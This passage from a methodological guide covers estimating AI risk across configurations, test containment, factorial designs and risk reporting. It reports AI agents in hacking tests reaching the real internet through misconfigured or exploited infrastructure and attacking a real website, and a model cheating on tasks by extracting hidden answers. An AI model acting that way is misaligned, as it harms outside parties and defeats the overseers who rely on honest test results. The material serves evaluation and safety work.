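For these users, a test with classifiers off comes close to measuring residual risk, although their tasks, tools and networks differ from AISI's. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a partner that uses Mythos 5 to test its own defences may give it a very similar task.

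A small group of trusted users can account for most of the harm, so a developer should estimate residual risk separately for each group. As an invented example, suppose the public gives a model 10 million tasks, the model attempts something harmful in 0.01% of them, and 1% of those attempts pass the safeguards. The result is 10 harmful outcomes. If trusted partners give the model 20,000 hacking tasks, it attempts harm in 0.5% of them, and nothing blocks those attempts, the result is 100 harmful outcomes.

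In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" rather than "very low", citing its increased uncertainty after the disclosures about hacking tests.

### Containment limits the choice of setup

The strongest setup for measuring capability may be too dangerous to run. Agents in three groups of tests in 2026 reached the real internet in different ways:

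| Test | Planned internet access | How the agents got access |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Open | AISI provided it |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | None | Irregular's environment had a configuration error |
| OpenAI's internal tests before the Hugging Face attack | None | The agents exploited flaws in shared infrastructure |

All three ran with reduced safeguards. Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. OpenAI's internal tests mainly involved an unreleased research model. A plan to keep the network off therefore gives little protection unless someone checks the connection and tests whether the agent can get around the restrictions.

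The risk of a containment failure also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. Anthropic notes that hacking tests run many thousands of times and reward persistence in working around obstacles.

After the incidents, Anthropic asked partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

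- By default, the test environment has no connection except to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the runs begin, the model tries to escape the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that someone could solve the task as written.
- The prompt states what is in and out of scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet".
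- A live monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the agent leaves the scope.

The wording of the scope matters. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so when they found a connection, they had a reason to think that everything on it was simulated. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if the tester has left access on by mistake.

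The developer and the tester also have to agree on these conditions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quotes an unnamed source who said that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected something different from tests with internet access. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on a test's scope with outside testers, considers requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and sets rules for monitoring and stopping a test.

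### What tighter network limits cost

In August, AISI announced that it was building finer controls over what its cyber ranges can connect to, and live monitoring that can block an action. It also said that testers would have to justify internet access instead of having it by default, and would check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI's *Blog* lists a 1 October update on the security changes AISI had recently made and the work that remained, so an assessor shouldn't assume that every August plan is complete.

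Limiting network access makes a capability test less realistic. If a real attacker would download a scanner or read a manual online, an agent without a connection may fail a task that the same model would complete for the attacker. The score is still a valid lower bound on the model's capability, but the assessor needs a larger safety margin above it.

Measuring that margin directly requires some runs with open internet access. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks in a sealed environment and 42% with internet access. With 25 runs in each condition, the standard error of the 12-point gap is about 13 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 4 points would take about 280 runs in each condition. If agents misbehaved as often as they did in AISI's test, about 23 of the 280 open runs would include unsanctioned actions against real services.

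An easier compromise is to provide local copies of common tools and manuals, and perhaps access to a short list of approved sites. This probably restores much of the agent's ability to attack an ordinary server, because many of the tools it needs are well known. The agent may still lack a tool that nobody thought to include. Evaluators also can't learn from this setup whether the agent would attack an outside project, because the agent can't reach one. AISI discovered that behaviour only because the agent had internet access. A simulated internet, as in AISI's September tests of Astra, can reveal the behaviour without endangering anyone, but the agent may recognise the simulation.

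Live monitoring also affects the results. If the monitor ends a run as soon as an agent leaves the scope, the tester learns that the agent made an attempt but not how far it would have gone. A false alarm can end a run that would have succeeded. If the monitor ends 8 runs in 100 and the agent solves the task in 40 of the others, the success rate without the monitor could be from 40% to 48%. The report should give that range and the number of runs the monitor ended.

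### Choosing a combination

An assessor can find the claim they want to make in the last column of this table, then read across the row to the setup it requires. If the team can't provide the containment for that setup, it should choose a safer row and make the narrower claim.

| Safeguard state | Network access | Containment needed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All product safeguards on | The same as the product's | Test accounts, copies of real data and a way to stop the run | Residual risk in ordinary use, if the users and tasks are representative |
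| All product safeguards on, with testers attacking them | Only the product and systems the testers own | The same, plus secure storage for any successful attack | The share of attacks that pass, for each level of attacker skill |
| The reduced safeguards that trusted partners or staff have | A copy of their network, with no route to outsiders | A hardened environment and live monitoring | Residual risk for those users, apart from harm that needs a real outside connection |
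| Classifiers off, ordinary model | Simulated | No route to any real system | How often the model attempts unsanctioned actions in the chosen situations |
| Classifiers off, helpful-only model | None | A hardened environment, with its isolation verified before each evaluation | A lower bound on capability |
| Classifiers off, helpful-only model | Local copies of tools and a short list of approved sites | The same, plus live monitoring that can block actions | A closer lower bound for an attacker who uses common tools |
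| Classifiers off, helpful-only model | Open internet | All of the above, plus constant human supervision and a written agreement with the developer | The most realistic estimate of an attacker's capability, for questions that no safer setup can answer |

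## Measuring how much the result depends on the configuration

A risk figure from any of these setups describes one configuration. If the online shop tests its coding agent and then gives it a new tool, the old figure may still be roughly right or may be far too low. The shop can find out which by running a sensitivity analysis, in which it deliberately varies the settings and measures how much the result changes.

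### Why changing one setting at a time can mislead

The simplest method is to start from the reference configuration, change one setting, run the same tasks again, and then do the same for the next setting. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent switches off a security check without being asked to. It varies two settings, with these invented results:

| | Agent asks before risky steps | Prompt tells the agent to finish without asking |
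|---|---|---|
| Can edit the website's code | 1% | 2% |
| Can also run commands on the live server | 3% | 16% |

The extra tools alone raise the rate from 1% to 3%, and the autonomy prompt alone raises it from 1% to 2%. Together they raise it to 16%. A team that tested each change only separately would underestimate the combined rate, because adding the two effects gives 4% and multiplying them gives 6%.

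An agent can do the most damage when it has server access and acts without asking a programmer for approval. If it has to ask, the programmer refuses its worst requests, and if it has no server access, it can't reach much even without that check.

Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one setting depends on another. Its size is the gap between the actual rate and the sum:

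16 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 12 points.

How much risk the tools add therefore depends on whether the agent asks first. They add 2 points if it does and 14 if it doesn't. The earlier ARC Prize results for GPT-6 Astra show a real interaction of this kind. Maximum reasoning added about 27 points in the standard scaffold but only about 2 with the provider adapter, where scores had little room to rise.

### Testing combinations

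A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings. Two settings with two options each need four configurations, and three such settings need eight. The design uses runs efficiently because, with 200 runs in each of the shop's four configurations, all 800 help estimate the average effect of server access. The estimated interaction would be 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18.

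The number of combinations doubles with each new setting, so ten settings would need 1,024 configurations. A fractional factorial design tests only a subset. With five settings, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each setting and the interaction of each pair, provided that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. That assumption is risky in safety work, because an accident may need three things to go wrong at once. A team that uses a fractional design should still test the combination that looks most dangerous.

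### Showing that a setting makes little difference

One result can cover several configurations if the setting that differs between them doesn't matter. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that the setting is irrelevant, because a small test will miss most differences.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the configurations are alike. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would be willing to ignore. It then concludes that two configurations are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

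This takes a lot of data. If two configurations both have a true rate of 5% and the margin is 2 points either way, the team needs about 2,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of passing. The margin also has to suit the baseline. Two points may be negligible for a benchmark score of 75%, but for the shop's agent the same margin would allow the harm to triple, from 1% to 3%.

Often a test produces no harmful runs. The formula used earlier for session logs, 3/n, then gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate after n harmless runs. After 100 harmless runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. If the shop saw no harm in 100 runs without server access and none in 100 runs with it, the true rates could still be 1% and 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 harmless runs.

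The rule applies to independent runs, and repeats of one task are rarely independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the shop runs 30 scenarios ten times each. If each scenario always ends the same way, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%.

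### A factorial test with 60,112 answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* applies these methods on a much larger scale. Its only author, David Gringras of Harvard University, tested six models on four safety benchmarks in four configurations. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 scored answers. He registered his main hypotheses and a 2-point equivalence margin before collecting the data.

The benchmarks test different things:

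- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about social bias. Some of its passages contain the answer, and for the others the right choice is that nobody can tell.
- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test has 500 opinion questions in which a user expresses a view, and scores whether the model resists agreeing.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 prompts, of which the model should refuse 125 and answer 375.

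In the direct-access configuration, the model was called once with no scaffold. ReAct let the model work in up to five rounds with a few simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the draft answer, and the original could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split each question into parts, separate calls known as workers answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

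With direct access, 75.9% of answers were safe by the benchmarks' definitions. The table gives the change in percentage points with each scaffold, and an asterisk marks the differences that passed the equivalence test:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
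| All four | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds each lowered the overall score by 0.8 points. These drops were statistically significant but also passed the equivalence test, which can happen when a sample is large enough to detect a difference too small to matter.

However, the averages hide larger effects on single benchmarks, where only four of the twelve comparisons passed. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. The bottom row alone would wrongly suggest that adding a critic makes little difference to social bias scores.

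A lower score also doesn't always mean more harmful answers. With the critic, accuracy on BBQ fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. The critic was instructed to look for bias, which may have made the model less likely to name anyone.

A follow-up experiment with 14,400 records supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the review instructions. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while strong warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. The wording of a scaffold's instructions can therefore matter as much as its structure, so an assessor who records only that the scaffold is "multi-agent" omits part of the configuration.

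### Opposite effects on different models

The sycophancy results under map-reduce show why the model belongs in the factorial design too. These are the shares of answers in which each model resisted agreeing with the user:

| Model | Direct access | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
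| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, is missing because the provider had answered these questions with an older version. The average change was almost zero, but a team that tested only Opus would conclude that map-reduce makes models more sycophantic, and a team that tested only Llama would conclude the opposite.

One possible cause is what each model includes in the parts when it splits up the question. If the parts mention the user's politics, values or opinions, the workers get the same cue to agree. Answers were sycophantic in 74.6% of cases where the parts mentioned these details and in 60.3% where they didn't. Opus passed these details on in about half of its questions and Llama in about a quarter. This analysis came after the results and can't establish the cause, but it is a reason to check what a scaffold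 passes between calls.

### Why map-reduce lowers scores

The workers usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras recorded the input to each call for 150 questions, some of which had no options. Signs of answer options appeared in the input to the splitting step for 75 questions, but in at most five inputs at any worker position. The final call received the full question again, so it had to choose an option using notes that were usually written without the options.

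To test this explanation, he added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct access | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
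| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Losing the options seems to explain most of the drop for three models, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so the remaining loss could have several causes. A small test of LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, supports the view that losing the options lowers scores. Its version of map-reduce, which shows workers the original question, lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 points for the study's own version on the same questions.

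Much of the 7.3-point drop therefore comes from a mismatch between the scaffold and a multiple-choice test. The mismatch would still affect anyone who used this scaffold for multiple-choice questions, but the drop is weak evidence that map-reduce makes a model more willing to cause harm.

### Question format

Because map-reduce had interfered with the answer options, Gringras also measured the effect of question format. He gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, with and without a simple scaffold, for 4,400 answers in total.

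| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Question format moved these scores by about 5 to 20 points, and on sycophancy it also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 57% to 42% on multiple-choice questions but lost 60% to 75% on open-ended ones. A fifth set of questions, on facts about AI, showed no clear difference, but it had only ten items.

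Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from a lenient or strict judge rather than from the models' answers. The gap is still a good reason to test the shop's assistant with open-ended questions, the form that customers use.

Open-ended scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA were higher than multiple-choice scores, whereas map-reduce lowered scores on both. Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones therefore does not by itself explain the map-reduce drop.

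### What 0.5% of the variance means

The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The small share for scaffolds does not prove that they hardly matter.

The shop's figures show what is wrong with that reading. Suppose half of its runs have a 1% rate of harm and half have a 3% rate. The overall rate is 2%, so the total variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Each group's rate is 0.01 away from the overall rate, so the variance between the groups is 0.01² = 0.0001. The share explained is

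0.0001 / 0.0196 ≈ 0.5%.

Most of the variance in yes-or-no outcomes comes from differences between individual runs, which left 77.6% of it unexplained in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A setting that triples the rate of harm can therefore explain just 0.5% of the variance.

The scaffold's 0.5% is also an average effect, so a scaffold that helps one model and harms another adds little to it. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained a further 1.5%. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst configurations were 47.5 points apart. The large share for benchmarks mostly reflects differences in their difficulty. With direct access, models gave safe answers to 91% of BBQ questions and 34% of sycophancy questions.

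The figure does support the narrower conclusion that, for these models and tests, knowing the scaffold would barely help predict whether a randomly chosen answer was safe. That is useful for someone planning a broad survey of benchmarks, but the shop can learn almost nothing from it about its own agent.

### Why one safety score is hard to justify

A company might still want to average all the results into one safety score per model. Whether this is reasonable depends on how stable the models' relative positions would be with different scaffolds and benchmarks. Gringras estimated this with a generalizability coefficient, which ranges from 0, where the differences in average score depend entirely on the choice of tests, to 1, where they would stay the same with other tests of the same kind.

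His estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the data are consistent with anything from a useless score to a very good one. The interval is wide partly because only five models had complete data, so it doesn't prove that a single score is unreliable. But a company that bases a release decision on such a score needs evidence that the score is reliable, which this study doesn't provide. Doubling the number of scaffolds to eight and tripling the number of benchmarks to twelve would raise the projected coefficient only to 0.51.

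Even a reliable average would be the wrong figure for many decisions. For example, a team that plans to run Opus in a map-reduce scaffold needs the result for that combination.

### How far the findings apply

The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. None of them tests whether an agent attacks a server or deletes data, and Gringras leaves open whether such tests are equally sensitive to format and scaffold.

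The scaffolds were simple. The ReAct agent had a calculator, a notepad and a tool that searched only the prompt, and it used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. Its near-zero average effect does not show that access to payments or a live server is harmless. In the simulated bank described earlier, tools that could move money were associated with much larger changes in behaviour.

The study also has only one author, and it has a conflict of interest because Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, did most of the work of building the test software. When Opus's results are excluded, the map-reduce drop shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. This check can't rule out that the prompts or scoring rules happen to suit Opus. Simple favouritism is less likely because Opus had the largest overall drop under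 map-reduce. Even so, another team should repeat the work with software built using a different model. All six models also date from February 2026 or earlier.

### Separating configuration effects from scoring effects

A result can change a great deal even if the configuration stays the same, depending on how people score the same runs. In June, METR (2026) published an extreme example from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

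METR calculated the model's time horizon for a 50% success rate in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. If one team tested a plain scaffold and counted cheating as failure, and another tested an elaborate scaffold and counted cheating as success, they might attribute a large gain to the scaffold when it came from the scoring.

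Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the most sensible for a claim about what the model can do within a task's rules. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass an automatic check. Leaving out the runs with cheating isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

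METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. A comparison of two scaffolds should therefore apply the same scoring rule to both and report the cheating rate next to each score. Otherwise, a prompt that discourages cheating could look like one that makes the model less capable.

Statistical choices also affect the result. METR (2026) examined these in March, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about 12 hours. Fitting a different reasonable curve to the results lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus to about 7 hours. The choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

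In one check, METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A team comparing configurations should therefore look at raw success rates on short, medium and long tasks before relying on a fitted summary.

Scoring software can also produce false effects. An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used keywords to detect refusals. That method classified 39.3% of the intermediate calls in one exploratory test as leaking harmful information, but the figure was 4.4% when a language model judged the same answers. In another test, a program read the pronoun "I" as answer choice I, which contributed to a 48-point gap between two agent toolkits. Correcting the error reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found it by reading the answers alongside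 their scores, after his statistical checks had missed it.

### A minimal design for a small team

The shop can run a useful sensitivity analysis with 1,000 runs if it limits the number of settings:

1. **Choose two settings.** Pick the ones most likely to increase harm together, such as server access and the autonomy prompt. Use the ordinary value of each and the riskiest value that the shop would realistically allow.
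2. **Write 100 different scenarios.** Run each one once in all four configurations, for a total of 400 runs. New scenarios add more information than repeats, and using the same set throughout prevents differences in difficulty from looking like effects of the settings.
3. **Fix the scoring rules in advance.** Decide how to count refusals, crashes, blocked attempts and cheating. Hide the configuration from whoever scores the runs, then read every run marked harmful and a sample of the rest.
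4. **Report all four rates.** Give each one an interval, and use 3/n as the upper bound where there were no harmful runs.
5. **Repeat the two most important configurations.** Run the reference configuration and the worst one on 300 new scenarios, since the highest of four rates may be partly due to chance.

If the rates match the invented ones above, the first 400 runs would give these results:

| Configuration | Harmful runs | 95% interval |
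|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 of 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Autonomy prompt only | 2 of 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Server access only | 3 of 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Both | 16 of 100 | 10.1% to 24.4% |

The test is large enough to detect the dangerous combination, with an interaction of 12 percentage points and an interval of roughly 3 to 21, but the test is too small to rank the other three configurations. Reliably distinguishing a 1% rate from a 3% rate would take about 770 runs of each configuration, and the shop may not need to know the difference if it has already decided never to combine the two settings.

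A team that can test only two configurations should test the reference and the combination of both risky settings. If the upper bound for the combination is acceptably low, the two intermediate configurations are probably safe too. This shortcut fails if one setting suppresses the effect of the other. For example, a prompt that includes an instruction to work without asking might also include one to stay away from the live server, so the combined test would not reveal the danger of server access on its own.

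## Combining the results into a risk statement and reporting it

Measuring several configurations gives an assessor several rates, but the person deciding on a release often wants one number. Reasonable ways of producing that number can give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Three summaries of the same results

Suppose a large online shop expects its model to handle a million tasks next quarter, in four configurations with these invented figures:

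| Configuration | Share of tasks | Tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant: answers customers' questions | 70% | 0.01% |
| Order assistant: edits orders with staff approval | 25% | 0.1% |
| Page writer: drafts product pages overnight | 4.9% | 1% |
| Server agent: runs commands on the live website without approval | 0.1% | 10% |

The most common configuration, the chat assistant, has a rate of 0.01%. The maximum is the server agent's 10%. The average weighted by use is

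0.70 × 0.01% + 0.25 × 0.1% + 0.049 × 1% + 0.001 × 10% = 0.091%.

At that average, the shop should expect about 910 harmful actions in the quarter: 70 from the chat assistant, 250 from the order assistant, 490 from the page writer and 100 from the server agent. The page writer handles fewer than one task in 20 but accounts for more than half of the harmful actions.

The average also depends on how much people use each configuration. If the page writer's share of tasks rises to 20% and the chat assistant's share falls by the same amount, the average rises to about 0.24%, even though no configuration has become more dangerous. The chat assistant's rate and the maximum stay the same. Anyone who publishes an average should therefore include the usage shares and their date, so that readers can recalculate it when usage changes.

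### Matching the summary to the decision

The weighted average is the most useful figure when harm is frequent and each instance does limited damage. If each harmful action takes staff 20 minutes to fix, 910 of them will take about 300 hours. A manager who applied the chat assistant's rate to every task would plan for only 100 harmful actions, and one who applied the maximum would plan for 100,000.

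The average is a poor measure of the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose each of the server agent's tasks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying the customer database, and no other configuration can do this. The average chance across all the shop's tasks is only one in ten million, but the server agent will do 1,000 tasks in the quarter, so the chance of losing the database that quarter is 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%. The shop therefore needs to know the rate in the dangerous configuration and how many tasks it will run there. If an attacker can choose the configuration, the maximum risk across configurations is a better measure than the average, because the dangerous configuration's small share of past use doesn't show how often the attacker will choose it.

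A threshold that triggers safeguards should apply to each configuration separately. Suppose the shop requires staff approval in any configuration with a rate above 1%. The server agent's rate is ten times this limit, but someone who compared only the average with the limit would miss that. The page writer's estimated rate is exactly 1%. If that estimate comes from 490 harmful actions in 49,000 past tasks, the 95% interval is about 0.9% to 1.1%, so the shop should decide before testing whether to compare the estimate or the upper end of the interval with the limit.

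For a threshold on dangerous capabilities, the relevant figure is the best score the stated actor could achieve, including a margin for weak elicitation, regardless of shares of use.

The rate in the most common configuration applies much more narrowly, to customers who use only the chat assistant.

### Adding severity

So far, a bad draft of a product page counts as much as a broken website. Adding an average cost for each harmful action changes the ranking:

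| Configuration | Harmful actions | Average cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 70 | $20 | $1,400 |
| Order assistant | 250 | $50 | $12,500 |
| Page writer | 490 | $2 | $980 |
| Server agent | 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

The page writer causes the most harmful actions but has the lowest total cost. The server agent ranks third in number of harmful actions but accounts for over 98% of the cost.

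Severity also determines which changes in use matter. If the page writer grows to 20% of tasks, the average rate rises 2.6-fold, but the total cost rises by only about 0.3%. If the server agent grows from 0.1% to 0.2% of tasks, the total cost almost doubles, but a shop that monitored only the average rate could overlook the change because that rate rises only from 0.091% to 0.101%.

The severity scale has to be wide enough to reflect these differences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) calculates a safety score as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. If the page writer's errors are low severity and the server agent's are high, the page writer contributes 490 × 0.25 = 122.5 and the server agent 100 × 1 = 100. The page writer would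 still look worse, because the highest weight is only four times the lowest, while the shop's costs differ by a factor of 5,000. These weights may be adequate for comparing agents on the same benchmark, but not for adding up losses.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They instead treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

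Some harms, such as deaths, are difficult to price, so an assessor can set a separate limit for each severity level, as aviation does. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The shop could accept up to 1,000 minor errors a quarter, but no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the customer database. The server agent would far exceed the second limit.

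### The case for and against a headline number

Probabilistic risk assessment is used in nuclear power and aerospace to estimate the likelihood and severity of consequences from different chains of events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity bands for each risk and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

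Their framework offers good reasons to want a combined figure. Benchmark scores, attack tests and expert judgements use different scales, so someone has to convert them to a common scale before comparing them with a limit on acceptable risk. Doing the conversion openly also exposes assumptions that might otherwise go unnoticed. People outside the company may need a figure too, including insurers, who have to set premiums. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, says that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting.

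The main argument against a headline number is that it can look far more certain than it is. An engineer can estimate a power grid's risk of failure from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and that an AI system may find ways to fail that nobody anticipated. Where past data are scarce, they therefore recommend estimates to the nearest order of magnitude instead of precise probabilities.

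Such rough estimates are often enough. Suppose the shop knows only that the server agent's rate is between 3% and 30%, and that each harmful action costs between $3,000 and $30,000. Its expected cost per task is between $90 and $9,000. The order assistant's expected cost is five cents per task, so the server agent is the more urgent problem anywhere in that range. Rough bands are less useful when two options are close. They can also mislead readers about the size of a change, because a rise from 0.091% to 0.24% crosses a boundary at 0.1%, while a much larger rise from 0.11% to 0.9% stays within one band.

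A headline number is most likely to mislead when people reuse it for another decision. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. The shop could reduce this danger by reporting a few figures together: "We expect about 910 harmful actions next quarter, costing about $1 million, almost all from the server agent, which takes a harmful action in one task in ten."

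### What the reporting standards ask for

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators ends with six items that a report should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed standard with 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and usually a stricter one for full credit. The standard covers question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but much of it applies to other tests.

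| Information | OpenAI's list | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability ceiling or tests safeguards | The capability and threat, and the scores that would rule the capability in or out |
| Configuration | Model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards | Model version, how it differs from the released one, and any tools or scaffold |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and, where relevant, cost per success | Limits such as maximum tokens or time, for full credit |
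| Elicitation | Scaffold choices, and how closely the test reflects the claim | Prompting, sampling, tools and fine-tuning |
| Safeguards | Included in the tested system | Which were active, and how hard testers tried to get around them |
| Validity checks | Reward hacking, evaluation awareness, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance | Quality of the grading, and the effect of refusals |
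| Uncertainty | Not listed | A confidence interval or similar measure, and the number of runs |
| Results in other setups | Not listed | The results, or a statement that nobody ran such tests |

The two lists complement each other. OpenAI's is better suited to agents because its items include the full budget and checks for cheating. McCaslin and colleagues focus more on whether a reader can interpret the score. They want developers to say whether they set thresholds before or after the test, and to compare the result with human performance where appropriate.

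STREAM also encourages developers to report the mean and maximum scores. The mean describes the model's typical behaviour, and the maximum usually reveals its most concerning output. However, both figures can come from repeated runs of one configuration, so a developer could report them and still omit the riskiest configuration.

US guidance is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's recommendations to release transcripts and qualify claims, and asks NIST to add worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity. The researchers' own transcripts from a customer service test showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A shop would want to know this before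 giving an assistant access to refunds, but the final scores did not show it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, has built on NIST's draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators record each change they make when refining a test, the reason for it and its effect on the result. Such a log takes little effort to keep and gives readers some idea of how much the score depends on the setup. But the guidance is mainly about automated capability tests. It doesn't cover safeguard and propensity tests, and it refers readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing agents.

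OpenAI's list and STREAM both omit an important item, a list of the untested configurations. If the shop left its server agent out of the assessment, it could truthfully claim to have covered 99.9% of use. The average would be about 0.081% instead of 0.091%, which wouldn't look wrong, but the assessment would miss over 98% of the expected cost.

### A completed report

Here is what the shop might report about its server agent after a test on 200 different tasks:

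| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for |
| Exact configuration | Model version and date, full system prompt, scaffold version, and permission to run commands on a copy of the live server without approval |
| Budget | One attempt per task, with up to 2 million tokens and one hour |
| Elicitation | Real task descriptions from staff, with no hints towards harm |
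| Safeguards | All the product's filters on |
| Result | 20 harmful runs in 200 (10%), with a 95% interval of 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Validity checks | Two people read all 20 harmful runs and 40 others; the model mentioned a test in six runs, one of them harmful |
| How far the result moved | With staff approval required, 4 harmful runs in 200 (2%), with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Untested configurations | Web browsing, tasks longer than an hour, and instructions in French |

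The result with staff approval is the most useful for the decision. If it holds in practice, requiring approval would cut the server agent's expected cost from $1 million to about $200,000 a quarter. The shop might still find $200,000 too much for 1,000 tasks.

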